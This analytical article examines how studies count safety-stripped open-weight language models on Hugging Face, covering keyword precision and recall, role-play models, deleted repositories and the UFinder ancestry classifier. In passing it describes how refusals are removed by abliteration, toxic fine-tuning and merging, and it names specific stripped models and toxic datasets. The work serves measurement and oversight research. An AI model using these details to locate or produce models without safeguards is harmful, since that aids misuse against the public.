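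Somebody could have done a basic check of precision in a few days by reading a random 300 of the accepted pages. If about 90 percent of them had been correct, the margin of error would have been three or four percentage points. Sokhansanj did a check of this size for another task, using GPT-5 to grade his test models' answers. He graded 300 of them by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with him on 99.3 percent. That result doesn't apply to 10a Labs' classifier, because a grader has the whole answer in front of it, while a classifier may have to decide from a name and two tags whether somebody altered a model's weights. A human reader would struggle with some of those pages too, so a proper check would also involve running some of the models.

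Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many stripped models the search missed. A researcher would need to find stripped models some other way, then check how many of them were among the 17,727 candidates.

### How the choices affect the totals

The table gives the main choices in each study and the direction in which each one probably moves the total.

| Choice | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
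|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 18 English terms, some very broad: up | 55 terms in several languages: up |
| Fields searched | more than names, cards uncertain: up | not stated: unknown |
| Crawls of known producers | none: down | 15 accounts: up |
| Removal of models that aren't stripped | none: up | GPT-5 rejects 30.3% of candidates: down |
| Doubtful cases | kept if they might generate text: up | left to GPT-5: unknown |
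| Period | up to 9 September 2025: down | January 2024 to early March 2026: up at the end, down at the start |
| Datasets | left out: down | 178 included: up slightly |

The headline figures also aren't directly comparable, because Sokhansanj's 8,608 includes repackaged copies and 10a Labs' 3,471 does not. The closest equivalent to his figure is 12,182, 10a Labs' total without the datasets.

Much of the remaining difference arises because the two counts cover different dates. 10a Labs reports that uploads peaked in early 2026, at up to 1,077 models a month. At that rate, the four and a half months after Heretic's release added at most about 4,850 models, which leaves at least 7,300 from January 2024 to October 2025. Sokhansanj's count ends about seven weeks before the end of that period and also includes models from 2023. The two methods therefore give similar totals for roughly the same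 period.

Different errors could have produced the two studies' similar totals, so the totals don't necessarily confirm each other. Sokhansanj had no step for removing wrong hits, while 10a Labs used additional terms and crawls that could find models he missed. If 30.3 percent of his repositories were also wrong hits, about 6,000 would remain. But there is no reason to expect the same percentage, since the two studies used different terms and 10a Labs' rejects include whatever ordinary models it collected from the 15 crawled accounts.

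Comparing the two lists of repositories would be more informative than comparing their totals, which could be similar by coincidence even if each list contained thousands of repositories that the other lacked. The agreement would be meaningful if most of the repositories from before September 2025 appeared in both lists.

A researcher would need the lists as they stood when the data was collected, because running the searches again would give different results. For instance, Triangle104's account and models have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. That account had published 936 of the 8,164 compressed copies.

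## Which models does a keyword search wrongly include?

If 10a Labs had stopped after the keyword search, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* would have reported 17,727 repositories instead of 12,360, or 43 percent more. The 5,367 false positives that GPT-5 removed outnumber the 3,471 originals it kept. A study that separated copies from originals by file format, without checking whether anyone had changed a model's safety training, could in the worst case count all the false positives as originals. Three in five of its "originals" would then be wrong.

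10a Labs doesn't break the rejected repositories down by cause, so nobody outside the company can tell which kind of mistake is most common. Most of the identifiable examples come from Lin and colleagues, who name individual models they counted as uncensored.

### How often is a match wrong?

Lin and colleagues also tested keyword matching on 1,218 models presented as uncensored and 1,218 company and non-profit models whose descriptions mention safety training. They labelled a model "uncensored" if its metadata contained any of 15 terms, including "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". They report accuracy and recall of 74.18 percent and precision of 82.60 percent.

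The precision looks better than it is. If these figures described only the uncensored group, then with two groups of equal size a recall equal to the accuracy would force the precision to be 74.18 percent too. The reported figures must therefore be averages over both groups. Let *u* be the share of uncensored models that matched a term, and *c* the share of safety-trained models that did. Then:

- accuracy: (*u* + 1 − *c*) / 2 = 0.7418
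- average precision: ½ [*u* / (*u* + *c*) + (1 − *c*) / (2 − *u* − *c*)] = 0.8260

Two pairs of values satisfy both equations. Either *u* is about 0.996 and *c* about 0.512, or *u* is about 0.488 and *c* about 0.004. The second pair is impossible because 866 of the 1,218 uncensored models (71 percent) entered the test through their "uncensored" tag and must have matched, so *u* must be at least 0.71. The first pair means that about half of the safety-trained models contained one of the terms, and about 34 percent of all matches were wrong.

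That is close to the 30.3 percent that GPT-5 rejected for 10a Labs, but the similarity doesn't mean much. The test had one safety-trained model for every uncensored one, while ordinary models vastly outnumber stripped ones on the hub, which would raise the share of wrong matches. But a typical ordinary model on the hub is much less likely to match than one in the test, because companies tend to write long cards that discuss risks and most uploaders don't. Neither figure can be applied to Sokhansanj's search. The test does show that words like these are common on the pages of ordinary models, at least when a company wrote the page.

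### "Uncensored" in the political sense

Perplexity, an AI search company, further trained the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and published the result as r1-1776. Perplexity uses "uncensored" in this political sense on the model card. Lin and colleagues count r1-1776 among their uncensored models, where it ranks second by likes, with 2,167.

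Perplexity deliberately removed trained refusals from r1-1776, as the makers of safety-stripped variants do, so including it in the count is not simply an error. But Perplexity wanted the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and did not set out to make it help with fraud. Further training can weaken other refusals by accident, so someone would have to test r1-1776, rather than rely on the word on its card, to know how it responds to a request for a phishing email.

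Researchers' tests also mix political refusals with safety refusals. More than twenty of the fifty prompts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* concern Chinese regulation. Some are requests for help with fraud or hacking, but one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. r1-1776 would probably write the poem, and Sokhansanj's scoring would count that as compliance with an unsafe request.

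r1-1776 belongs in a count of every model from which people have removed refusals of any kind, but not in a count of models that could help a criminal, unless testing shows that it could. Either count is defensible, but the choice affects more than one repository because anyone who publishes a compressed copy of r1-1776 is likely to copy its card too.

Other search terms have everyday meanings unrelated to refusals. "Unlock", one of Sokhansanj's eighteen terms, is common in advertising copy about unlocking potential and productivity. "Freed" is worse because "freedom" begins with it. The hub's ordinary search also covers account names, so a search for "freed" would return the models of FreedomIntelligence, an account that publishes medical language models such as HuatuoGPT-o1. Sokhansanj's filter for model type probably would not remove them, since they are text generators.

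### Models that detect unsafe text

A keyword search can wrongly include tools that catch harmful text, because the people who build them use the same vocabulary as people who make safety-stripped models. A classifier that sorts messages into "safe" and "unsafe" will have both words on its page, and a jailbreak detector will usually have "jailbreak" in its name. Sokhansanj searched for "unsafe" and "jailbreak*", which can match these tools.

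His model-type filter drops classifiers by their task field, and the classification tasks he lists are "token-classification" and "sequence-classification". Hugging Face calls the task of sorting whole texts into categories "text-classification", which doesn't appear in his description of the list. If his program also omitted it, this filter would let most text classifiers through.

The filter's check for "bert" would still exclude many of these classifiers, because developers often build small ones on BERT, an older family of language models. But a jailbreak detector built on Llama or Qwen would pass that check too and stay in the count.

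A better list of tasks would not fully solve the problem, as Meta's Llama Guard shows. Llama Guard checks the messages going into and out of another model, and Lin and colleagues recommend it as a protection against misuse. It is a language model that writes its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", as text, so its task is text generation, which Sokhansanj's filter always keeps. Its name contains none of his search terms, so it would be counted only if his search covered the text of model cards, which is uncertain. A guard model with "jailbreak" in its name would be counted either way.

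### Cards that warn the reader

Developers who document their models carefully often warn that a model may produce offensive text, and a full-text search can match the warning. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J on the Pile, a large text collection, and states on their model cards that it contains lewd language. Lin and colleagues searched for "lewd", among other terms, which is probably how GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo became candidates for their study, though they also searched for 41 mainstream model names and could have found the models that way. They counted all four as uncensored.

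The same warning appears on the cards of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were published for research on how language models develop during training. Lin and colleagues call one of these, pythia-410m-deduped, an uncensored model. They noticed it because someone had trained it further on Hitler's speeches, books and letters to make HitlerGPT, an application that answered nearly all of the 192 toxic prompts they tried. But pythia-410m-deduped itself is a small model that was only pretrained, and nobody had removed any safety training from it.

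Lin and colleagues say that disclaimers can cause errors in their own system, which judges models by their descriptions and ancestry. For example, the system labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored, which they attribute to a disclaimer on the model's card about the risks of its output. They say the label was wrong because the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In this case their system may have been right by their own definition. Meta publishes two versions of the model, and only the one with "Instruct" at the end of its name received this training. Llama-3.2-1B is the pretrained version, but the two share much of their card text, including the description of the safety training, so a reader can easily attribute the training to the wrong one. If the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.1 counts as uncensored because it has no moderation mechanisms, then Llama-3.2-1B should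 count as well. Neither model counts under a definition that requires somebody to have removed refusals.

### Should role-play models count?

Role-play models are the hardest group to classify. The counts include them because Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" and "role-play", and Lin and colleagues searched for "NSFW" and "lewd".

Researchers were treating role-play models as uncensored before either study. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. It defines an uncensored model as one that can generate any content, however harmful, without intentional filtering or suppression, and it includes Pygmalion-13B in this class. PygmalionAI made that model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-13B on data that included explicit material, and it had a reputation for playing any role, including unethical ones. But Llama-13B had only been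 pretrained, so it had no trained refusals for the fine-tuning to remove.

Whether to count explicit role-play models can change the total substantially. In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found keywords for explicit role-play in the metadata of 3,446 of their 11,598 uncensored models, or 30 percent. Some of these models also declare other functions, such as writing malicious code, and would still be counted for those. Since 2,915 models in the whole set have more than one function, at least 531 have explicit role-play as their only one. Leaving out the models that qualify only through role-play would therefore lower the total by between 5 and 30 percent.

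#### The case for including them

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues reported this in a 2023 paper cited by 10a Labs, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* When the training data is harmful, very little is needed. Sokhansanj describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked examples, using a consumer graphics card for about an hour. The model then complied with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused.

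Role-play datasets, such as the 56 megabytes of conversation behind pygmalion-6b, can be far bigger than that. A model trained to refuse some requests would probably lose some of its refusals if it were then trained on a dataset of that size, full of scenes it would have declined to write.

Some makers of role-play models also mix in models that are already uncensored. One example from Lin and colleagues is llama-2-16b-nastychat, which merges Meta's safety-trained Llama-2-13b-chat with MLewd-L2-13B-v2-1. The MLewd model contributes what they call an "immoral expression capability". Another, SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated, combines six models for role-play and storytelling, two of them uncensored.

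Merging models doesn't necessarily remove all refusals. When Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to Konstanta-7B, a merge of two models, it answered 58 percent of them without using a known refusal phrase. The two original models likewise answered 85 and 47 percent. A role-play model made by merging may also refuse at a rate between those of its source models.

#### The case against

Whether a model will write sex scenes doesn't reliably predict whether it will help with crime. In the same tests, Lin and colleagues sorted their prompts into eleven categories. The models they had identified as uncensored answered 89 percent of malware requests but only 40 percent of requests for adult content, the lowest figure of the eleven. Each category had just five prompts, and these were not specifically role-play models. Still, if a model can answer most malware requests and refuse most sexual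 ones, another could well do the opposite, since someone who fine-tunes a model to write erotic dialogue has no particular reason to train it to write ransomware.

Role-play doesn't require a stripped model. 10a Labs found 92 projects on GitHub for explicit role-play or storytelling, and some run directly on DeepSeek's models. A role-play service may also use a stripped model that wasn't made for role-play. Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI, a commercial service for erotic role-play, ran on two Dolphin models, which Eric Hartford built as general-purpose assistants. Muah.AI had renamed them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)".

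The word "roleplay" also covers many uses that safety training isn't meant to prevent, such as practising for a job interview or writing dialogue for a video game. Searching for "NSFW" avoids most of these, but it includes models like Pygmalion-13B that never had refusals to remove.

Directly comparing role-play models with the safety-trained models they came from, on requests unrelated to sex or fiction, would help more than any of these arguments. Neither of the two studies did this. Lin and colleagues chose their test models by how they were made, taking twelve for each of four methods along with their source models, so their results can't be split by purpose.

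#### A workable rule

A reasonable way to decide which models to count is to ask, as 10a Labs does for originals, whether somebody intentionally modified the model's safety behaviour. SwallowMaid passes this test, judging by the "abliterated" in its name, though 10a Labs would list it with the merges. Pygmalion-13B does not count, because there was no safety behaviour to modify.

The rule is awkward to apply to role-play models that somebody fine-tuned from a safety-trained model without mentioning refusals. Many of these probably refuse fewer requests as a side effect of the fine-tuning. They fail the test of intention, but a user might not notice any difference between one of them and a deliberately stripped model. Researchers would do best to report these models separately, so that readers can include or exclude them.

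The hub's audience flag won't help to separate out the explicit role-play models. Lin and colleagues found the flag on 1,916 of their 11,598 models. Even if all 1,916 were explicit role-play models, more than 1,500 of the 3,446 explicit role-play models would still lack it.

### Models that nobody stripped

The largest distortion comes from models that appear in the count only because of how the researchers define "uncensored". These are the ten most downloaded models that Lin and colleagues count under their broad definition:

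| Model | Downloads (millions) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 20.0 | pretrained-only model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 12.0 | Mistral's own chat model |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.5 | Mistral's own chat model |
| gpt-neo-1.3B | 10.0 | pretrained-only model |
| gpt-neo-2.7B | 8.5 | pretrained-only model |
| zephyr-7b-β | 6.9 | chat model from a Hugging Face team |
| gpt-j-6b | 5.9 | pretrained-only model |
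| gpt-neo-125m | 5.7 | pretrained-only model |
| pygmalion-6b | 3.0 | role-play model made from a GPT-J model |
| starchat-β | 2.6 | coding assistant from a Hugging Face team |

None of the ten was made by removing trained refusals from a model. Five are pretrained-only models, with 50 million downloads in total. The two Instruct models are Mistral's own standard chat versions of its model. The closest to stripped models are zephyr-7b-β and starchat-β. The Hugging Face team that made them removed some of the alignment content from the training data, much as Hartford did for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, but started from models that had no refusals.

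Together the ten models have about 85 million downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model across 11,598 models, which implies a total of roughly 179 million. So these ten models, none of which is safety-stripped, account for 47 percent of all the downloads. Without them, the average falls to about 8,100.

Sokhansanj, who used a narrower search, recorded 43.1 million downloads for his 8,608 repositories, with no figure available for 837 of them. The ten models in the table together have about twice as many downloads as his whole dataset. Removing them from the other study's total still leaves 94 million, so they explain a large part of the gap between the two studies, but not all.

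The ranking by likes has the same problem. Of the ten most liked models, someone looking for stripped models would expect to find only dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b and WizardLM-13B-Uncensored. The other eight are r1-1776, pygmalion-6b, gpt-j-6b, two versions of Zephyr and three of Mistral's own models.

The definition also changes when the history begins. Lin and colleagues date the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, including gpt-j-6b, gpt-neo-2.7B and KoboldAI's Shinen. It is very unlikely that all 36 appeared that day, because Hugging Face started storing creation dates then and assigned that date to everything already on the site. More importantly, none of these three models had refusals to remove, so a history of safety stripping would start about a year later, in the spring of 2023.

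The wide definition suits Lin and colleagues' study because it is about crime. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, said it ran on GPT-J, but such claims need checking. The 2025 study repeats a report that another of these services, EscapeGPT, used GPT-J. But when Lin and colleagues examined EscapeGPT for their 2024 study, they found the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a setting called "jailbreak" in its network traffic. A classifier they had trained to recognise models by their output also identified the model as GPT-3.5.

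Even if criminals use GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1, most of the downloads presumably come from people with ordinary purposes, since developers fine-tune both models for many kinds of work. Someone who downloads Mistral-7B-v0.1 may just want a good small model to train, whereas anyone downloading WizardLM-13B-Uncensored has at least chosen a model with "uncensored" in its name. A combined download count for all three models measures how often people obtain models without safeguards, but it greatly overstates how often they obtain models whose safeguards someone has removed.

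## Which stripped models does a keyword search miss?

A keyword search overcounts when it returns wrong hits and undercounts when it misses stripped models. Wrong hits are easier to study because they are on the list and anyone can open their pages, whereas a missed model has to be found some other way.

### Brand names

Many makers publish stripped models under a brand name instead of a descriptive label. Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, has published 1,566 repositories, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. A name such as dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b contains none of the eighteen terms that Sokhansanj searched for. People who compress a model usually keep its name and add the format. A name search that misses Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition will therefore probably miss most of its 73 repackaged copies too.

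Models that people build products on often have brand names. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 52 web applications that offer uncensored text. The three most common were MythoMax-L2-13b (18 applications), lzlv_70b_fp16_hf (10) and dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b (6), and none of those names contains a search term. Lin and colleagues use "uncensored" in their wide sense, though, so the first two may not be safety-stripped.

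A search of names alone would also have missed BlackSheep-24B and XortronCriminalComputingConfig, which Sokhansanj's wider search found. Both were among the twenty modified models he tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. XortronCriminalComputingConfig, a merge that includes BlackSheep-24B, was the most compliant of the twenty, so a name search can miss very thoroughly stripped models. These two misses don't establish a 10 percent miss rate, because he chose the twenty largely by size and recency, and only from models his search had already found.

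A researcher can add brand names such as "dolphin" to the search terms, or crawl the accounts of known producers, as 10a Labs did with fifteen of them. Both methods require knowing the brand or account first.

### Pages with little on them

The model card for joey00072's ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B (*ToxicHermes*) describes the model as OpenHermes-2.5 plus the "toxic-dpo" dataset, names the training method and gives some sample code. It doesn't call the model uncensored or unfiltered. The header's nine tags include "dpo" (direct preference optimisation) and "rlhf" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and Lin and colleagues looked for both methods when they picked safety-trained models for comparison. A program that relied on tags could therefore easily classify ToxicHermes as safety-trained, but the model answered 51 of 55 harmful prompts without using a known refusal phrase.

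One of Sokhansanj's search terms, "unalign*", could still find ToxicHermes by luck, because the account that published the dataset is called "unalignment" and the dataset's full name is therefore unalignment/toxic-dpo-v0.1. Searching the whole model card for this term, including the header, would find ToxicHermes, but searching only model names would not. If another account had published the same dataset, neither search would find the model.

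When a model's card gives little information, so do the cards of its copies. *GGUF's of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*, the card of a compressed copy, describes it as a GGUF version and then reproduces the original card. A search that misses the original because of its card will miss this copy for the same reason.

Incomplete pages are fairly common even among the models that searches find. For 777 of its 12,360 repositories, 10a Labs could not determine which country the source model came from. Most of these were copies of models with invented names, and their pages did not identify a source model. Incomplete pages are presumably more common among the repositories it missed.

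Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 is a more doubtful case. Its name contains no keyword, but its makers started from a pretrained-only model, so a search for safety-stripped models should exclude it. Capybara, one of its three training datasets, is the dataset Lin and colleagues found most often, used to train 87 of their uncensored models. Each of those models would need the same check of whether its source model had any refusal behavior to remove.

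### New labels, misspellings and other languages

Any list of search terms becomes outdated, sometimes quickly, as people invent new labels. In 2026, Abliterlitics compared eleven altered copies of Gemma 4 12B. Sokhansanj's search terms, which he fixed by September 2025, match six of the eleven names. They miss two names whose only label is "heretic", along with "abliterix", "apostate" and "OBLITERATED", which differs from his term "abliterat*" in its first letter. Adding "heretic" and shortening "abliterat*" to "abliter*" would still miss "apostate" and "OBLITERATED".

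Eleven models that one project picked are far too few to estimate a general miss rate. A search that included tags would miss fewer models, since Heretic adds the tags "uncensored" and "abliterated" by default. It would still miss bw72's granite4.1-8B-Heretic, which lacks both tags and has no text on its model card.

A keyword search can also miss misspelled names. One Llama variant has "lorabilterated" in its name, with two letters swapped, so a literal search for "abliterat" doesn't match it. Triangle104 published it at six levels of compression, each in its own repository, so the misspelling could hide six entries. The hub's full-text search may still find such names, but a program that looks for the exact string won't.

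Neither keyword study mentions terms in any language other than English, Chinese and Japanese, so both searches could miss a model whose maker described it only in Russian or Korean. The number of such models is unknown. When 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use uncensored models, some common East Asian terms reached the site's limit of 1,000 results per query, and the company concluded that it had probably undercounted non-English applications. Although that search covered applications rather than models, it suggests that many people discuss these models in words that an English list leaves out.

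### Other hubs

Both keyword counts cover only Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the names and authors of their 11,598 uncensored models and found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope 1,670, Kaggle 83, John Snow Labs 78 and WiseModel one. These figures add up to 4,305, so some models were on more than one hub.

According to their pages, all of these models came from Hugging Face, so including them would add copies to a count but no new originals. Lin and colleagues searched only for models they already knew from Hugging Face, so they would have missed any original published only on ModelScope.

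Sokhansanj argues that the alternatives matter little because far fewer people use them, and because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. He is probably right about usage, but the point about regulation is less convincing, since Lin and colleagues found 1,670 models there that they count as uncensored. Some of those will be ordinary models, such as Mistral's own, but it is hard to believe that all of them are. 10a Labs also names Ollama, a registry of ready-to-run models, as one of the two main places where repackaged copies persist, but 10a Labs' own 12,182 models include none on Ollama.

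### Models that have disappeared

If an old keyword list lacked "heretic", a researcher can't correct the count just by adding the word and searching again, because a search returns the repositories that exist today, with their current names, tags and cards. Since the first search, some owners will have deleted or renamed models, and others will have added labels to old ones. Restricting the results to models created before the original cut-off date doesn't reverse these changes.

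A keyword search can't find models that are no longer on Hugging Face, and Triangle104's are the clearest example. 10a Labs had counted 936 compressed copies from this account, 11 percent of all the compressed copies in its data, before the account and its models disappeared. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them. If nothing else had changed, repeating the same search afterwards would find 11,246 models instead of 12,182. Someone comparing the two totals might mistake the loss of one account for declining interest in these models.

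A stored copy of *Llama*, one of Triangle104's lists, still shows the names, though not the weights, of some models the account had published, including an abliterated Llama 3.1 model at five or more levels of compression. Triangle104 also published one of the twenty modified models that Sokhansanj tested, a compressed Qwen2.5-32B variant, so nobody can now download that copy from the account to repeat his test.

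Deletions also make the early counts too low, so growth looks steeper than it was. 10a Labs dates each repository by when its owner published it, but could count only those that still existed when it collected its data. By then, a model from early 2024 could have been deleted at any time in the previous two years, compared with a few weeks for one from February 2026. Nobody has measured how many models people delete, so the size of this error is unknown. Researchers can avoid it in future by saving complete lists of models at regular intervals.

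### Could the hub's own warning flag replace keywords?

Searching for Hugging Face's standard tag for sensitive material, "not-for-all-audiences", would avoid the need for a list of keywords, but it would miss about five in six of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues studied. Only 1,916 of the 11,598 models (16.52 percent) had the tag.

The share is low partly because Lin and colleagues count many models that nobody would expect to carry a warning, such as Mistral's standard chat models. But even if half of the 11,598 were not really stripped and none of those had the tag, a search for the tag would still find only a third of the other half.

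In its documentation, Hugging Face tells uploaders to add the tag to a model card's header to indicate that the model is unsuitable for some audiences. This does not support Lin and colleagues' statement that Hugging Face had identified these 1,916 models and flagged them as violating its content policy. The tag also doesn't mean that a model breaks the rules. A user called Impulse2000 asked for the tag on another repository "to comply" with them.

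Hugging Face staff sometimes ask uploaders to add the tag, as lunarflu did in *Add tag "not-for-all-audiences" (NSFW)* and no-mad did for NSFW-3B. Some of the 1,916 tags may therefore have come from staff requests, but nobody has counted how many. The 16.52 percent is best understood as the share of models whose pages warn visitors about sensitive content, usually because the uploader chose to. It doesn't show that Hugging Face reviewed those 1,916 models, or that it examined the other 9,682 and let them pass.

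### Correcting a count for wrong hits and misses

If researchers knew a search's precision and recall, they could easily correct its total. Suppose a search returns *H* hits with precision *P*. It has then found *H* × *P* models that really are stripped. If its recall is *R* and the true number of stripped models is *N*, it has also found *R* × *N* of them. Setting the two equal and dividing by *R* gives:

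*N* = *H* × *P* ÷ *R*

10a Labs started with 17,727 candidates, of which GPT-5 accepted 12,182 as models. If GPT-5 sorted all of them correctly, *P* was 0.687 and *H* × *P* is simply 12,182. The true number then depends only on recall:

| Recall | True number of models | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 13,500 | about 1,400 |
| 0.75 | about 16,200 | about 4,100 |
| 0.5 | about 24,400 | about 12,200 |

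The three recall values in these rows are illustrations. The true recall is unknown and could be lower than 0.5.

The 74.18 percent that Lin and colleagues report should not be used as the recall of keyword matching, because the uncensored models in that test had already been labeled as uncensored. Most were included because of their "uncensored" tag, and the other 352 came from a website's list of uncensored models.

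Lin and colleagues' full set of 11,598 models doesn't give the missing figure either, because they found 15,732 of their 17,104 candidates by searching the hub for words like "uncensored" and "NSFW". Most unlabelled models would never have entered the study.

The formula also needs a separate recall for originals. Triangle104 chose models to compress by looking for uncensoring keywords, and if others who make copies do the same, labelled models will have more copies than unlabelled ones. A keyword search would then find a larger share of the copies than of the originals. If 10a Labs found most of the copies but only half of the originals, there would be about 6,900 originals instead of 3,471.

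The corrected total would still leave out private copies and models that accidentally lost their refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, because neither can be identified from labels.

### An audit that would measure recall

To measure recall, researchers could list every text-generating model on the hub, remove the search results, and check how many models in a random sample of the rest are stripped.

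Auditors would send each sampled model and its source model the same harmful requests. If the sampled model refused far less often, they would have to find out why, because ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce refusals. The training data might show the reason, as it does for ToxicHermes. Abliteration can also leave evidence in the weights, which auditors could look for by subtracting the source model's weights from the sampled model's. In basic abliteration, every column of the difference in each edited weight matrix is a multiple of the refusal direction, a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. Compression and more elaborate edits would make the pattern harder to see, so some cases would remain undecided.

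The sample would have to be large because stripped models are rare. Suppose the search had missed 4,100 stripped models among the 500,000 text-generating models it did not return, which would put its recall at 0.75. A random sample of 1,000 of those 500,000 would contain about eight stripped models. A count that small would be consistent with anything from about 1,700 to 7,900 missed models, or a recall between 0.61 and 0.88. Lin and colleagues allow ten minutes per model, so installing 1,000 models would take one machine about a week, plus the time needed for the source models and the tests. A sample of 4,000 would roughly halve the uncertainty but take about a month.

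Researchers could get more precision from the same effort by sampling unevenly. They might test one in ten of the unlabelled models from accounts that have already published stripped ones, and one in a thousand of the rest. Each stripped model found in the first group would count as ten in the final estimate, and each one found in the second group as a thousand.

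## Can a model's ancestry or a machine reading of its card do better than keywords?

A reader of the card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B can guess that the model is uncensored because its training dataset is toxic. Lin and colleagues wrote a program, UFinder, that makes this kind of inference for thousands of models. On models whose status they already knew, UFinder was right 98.85 percent of the time, while keyword matching was right 74.18 percent of the time. It is less clear whether ancestry explains the difference, or whether UFinder would do as well on stripped models that nobody has labelled.

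### How UFinder works

UFinder uses a graph of 17,104 text-generating models and 1,309 associated datasets, as they stood on 1 July 2025. Each model or dataset links to whatever was made from it, such as a model's fine-tunes, compressed copies and merges, or the models trained on a dataset. Lin and colleagues took the links from the metadata, so the graph contains only the ancestry that uploaders declared.

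For every node, they then collected the README text and the names of the source models and datasets it mentions. For models, they added the architecture and source-model name from the configuration file, which software needs to load the model. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converted each node's information into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

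A graph attention network, a kind of neural network for linked data, then mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours. The new vector for a node *v* is:

*h′ᵥ* = Σ *αᵥᵤ W hᵤ*

Here *hᵤ* is the original vector of node *u*, and *W* is a matrix whose values the network learns in training. The sum runs over *v* itself and the nodes linked to it. The attention score *αᵥᵤ* sets how much *u* contributes to the mixture. The network calculates it from the vectors of both nodes, and the scores for each *v* add up to 1. The network could learn, for instance, to give a toxic dataset a higher score than a set of coding exercises. A final step converts a model's mixed vector into probabilities for "censored" and "uncensored", and UFinder assigns the more probable label. It labels each dataset as censored, de-aligned or toxic.

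Lin and colleagues trained the network on labelled examples, which were 171 datasets and the same 2,436 models on which they tested keyword matching. Half of the models were uncensored and half were safety-trained. Two professionals spent five days checking that the descriptions of the safety-trained models claimed some form of safety training, and kept only the models they agreed on. The trained network labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models (68 percent) as uncensored.

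UFinder is meant for models like ToxicHermes, which has links from a toxic dataset and from a source model that Lin and colleagues also regard as uncensored. The network can use these links as evidence whether or not the word "uncensored" appears on the model's page.

### Two readings of the keyword score

Lin and colleagues compared UFinder with two simpler methods on the labelled models. The first matched 15 keywords against the metadata. The second, a machine reading, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, a definition of an uncensored model and the metadata of one model at a time, and asked it to answer 1 or 2. They trained UFinder on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. They also tried cut-down versions of UFinder, two of which are in the table.

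| Method | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 74.18% | 82.60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B reading the metadata | 85.43% | 88.29% |
| UFinder with a simpler method that spreads labels along the links | 86.95% | 89.18% |
| UFinder without the datasets | 98.32% | 98.33% |
| UFinder | 98.85% | 98.85% |

Lin and colleagues don't give separate error rates for uncensored and safety-trained models. Their averages imply two rates but don't show which group each belongs to. For keyword matching, the rates are about 51.2 and 0.4 percent. Keyword matching either missed about half of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged almost none of the safety-trained ones, or missed almost none of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged about half of the safety-trained ones.

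These possibilities would skew a count in opposite directions. If keyword matching misses half of the uncensored models, the total is far too low, though nearly every model it counts is uncensored. If it flags half of the safety-trained models, it finds nearly all the uncensored ones but also counts many that are safety-trained.

The published averages don't show which reading is right, but the choice of examples nearly does. Most of the uncensored models had the "uncensored" tag, so a program that searched the tags can't have missed half of the group. But the program may have searched only the prose of the cards, in which case it could have missed half. The other reading is also a little awkward, because about 620 models from companies and non-profits would have to contain a word from a list that includes "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". That is plausible only if some of the other twelve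 terms are much broader, such as "toxic".

The same calculation for Llama gives error rates of about 28.2 and 0.9 percent, but the tags don't help determine which rate applies to the uncensored models and which to the safety-trained ones. If Llama missed 28.2 percent of the uncensored models, it missed 344. It could have missed that many and still recognised every tagged model, because 352 of the uncensored models came from a directory website instead of the tag search. So Llama may have overlooked uncensored models without an obvious label, or it may have flagged more than a quarter of the safety-trained ones. UFinder's figures aren't ambiguous in this way, because both of its error rates are around 1 percent.

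### How much of the gain comes from ancestry?

UFinder was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the keyword program and Llama had none. An ordinary classifier trained on the same vectors, without the graph, would have been a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues don't report one, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the graph's links and how much from training.

The paper's other results suggest that the links are not the main source of the full system's accuracy. Label propagation, the method in the table that only spreads labels along links, was right 86.95 percent of the time, barely better than Llama. Removing the datasets from the full system, and with them every link between a model and its training data, lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, or 13 models out of 2,436. The attention scores don't seem to matter much either, since GraphSAGE,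 a graph network that doesn't use them, reached 98.81 percent.

Even a classifier without the graph would have some information about ancestry. Lin and colleagues add each model's declared sources to its text before converting the text to a vector, so the vector for ToxicHermes includes the name of its toxic dataset. The graph's links add the contents of the dataset's page. This should help most when a source's name is uninformative, as with the de-aligned dataset Capybara.

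Using ancestry can also cause errors. Lin and colleagues found that UFinder misclassified uncensored models and datasets that had more links to censored relatives than to uncensored ones. For this reason, it labelled the dataset code_bagel censored, although its maker claims it is uncensored. UFinder also missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, which has neither a description nor declared ancestry. A search of model names for "uncensored" would have found it. UFinder's vectors don't appear to include the repository's name, which would explain the mistake.

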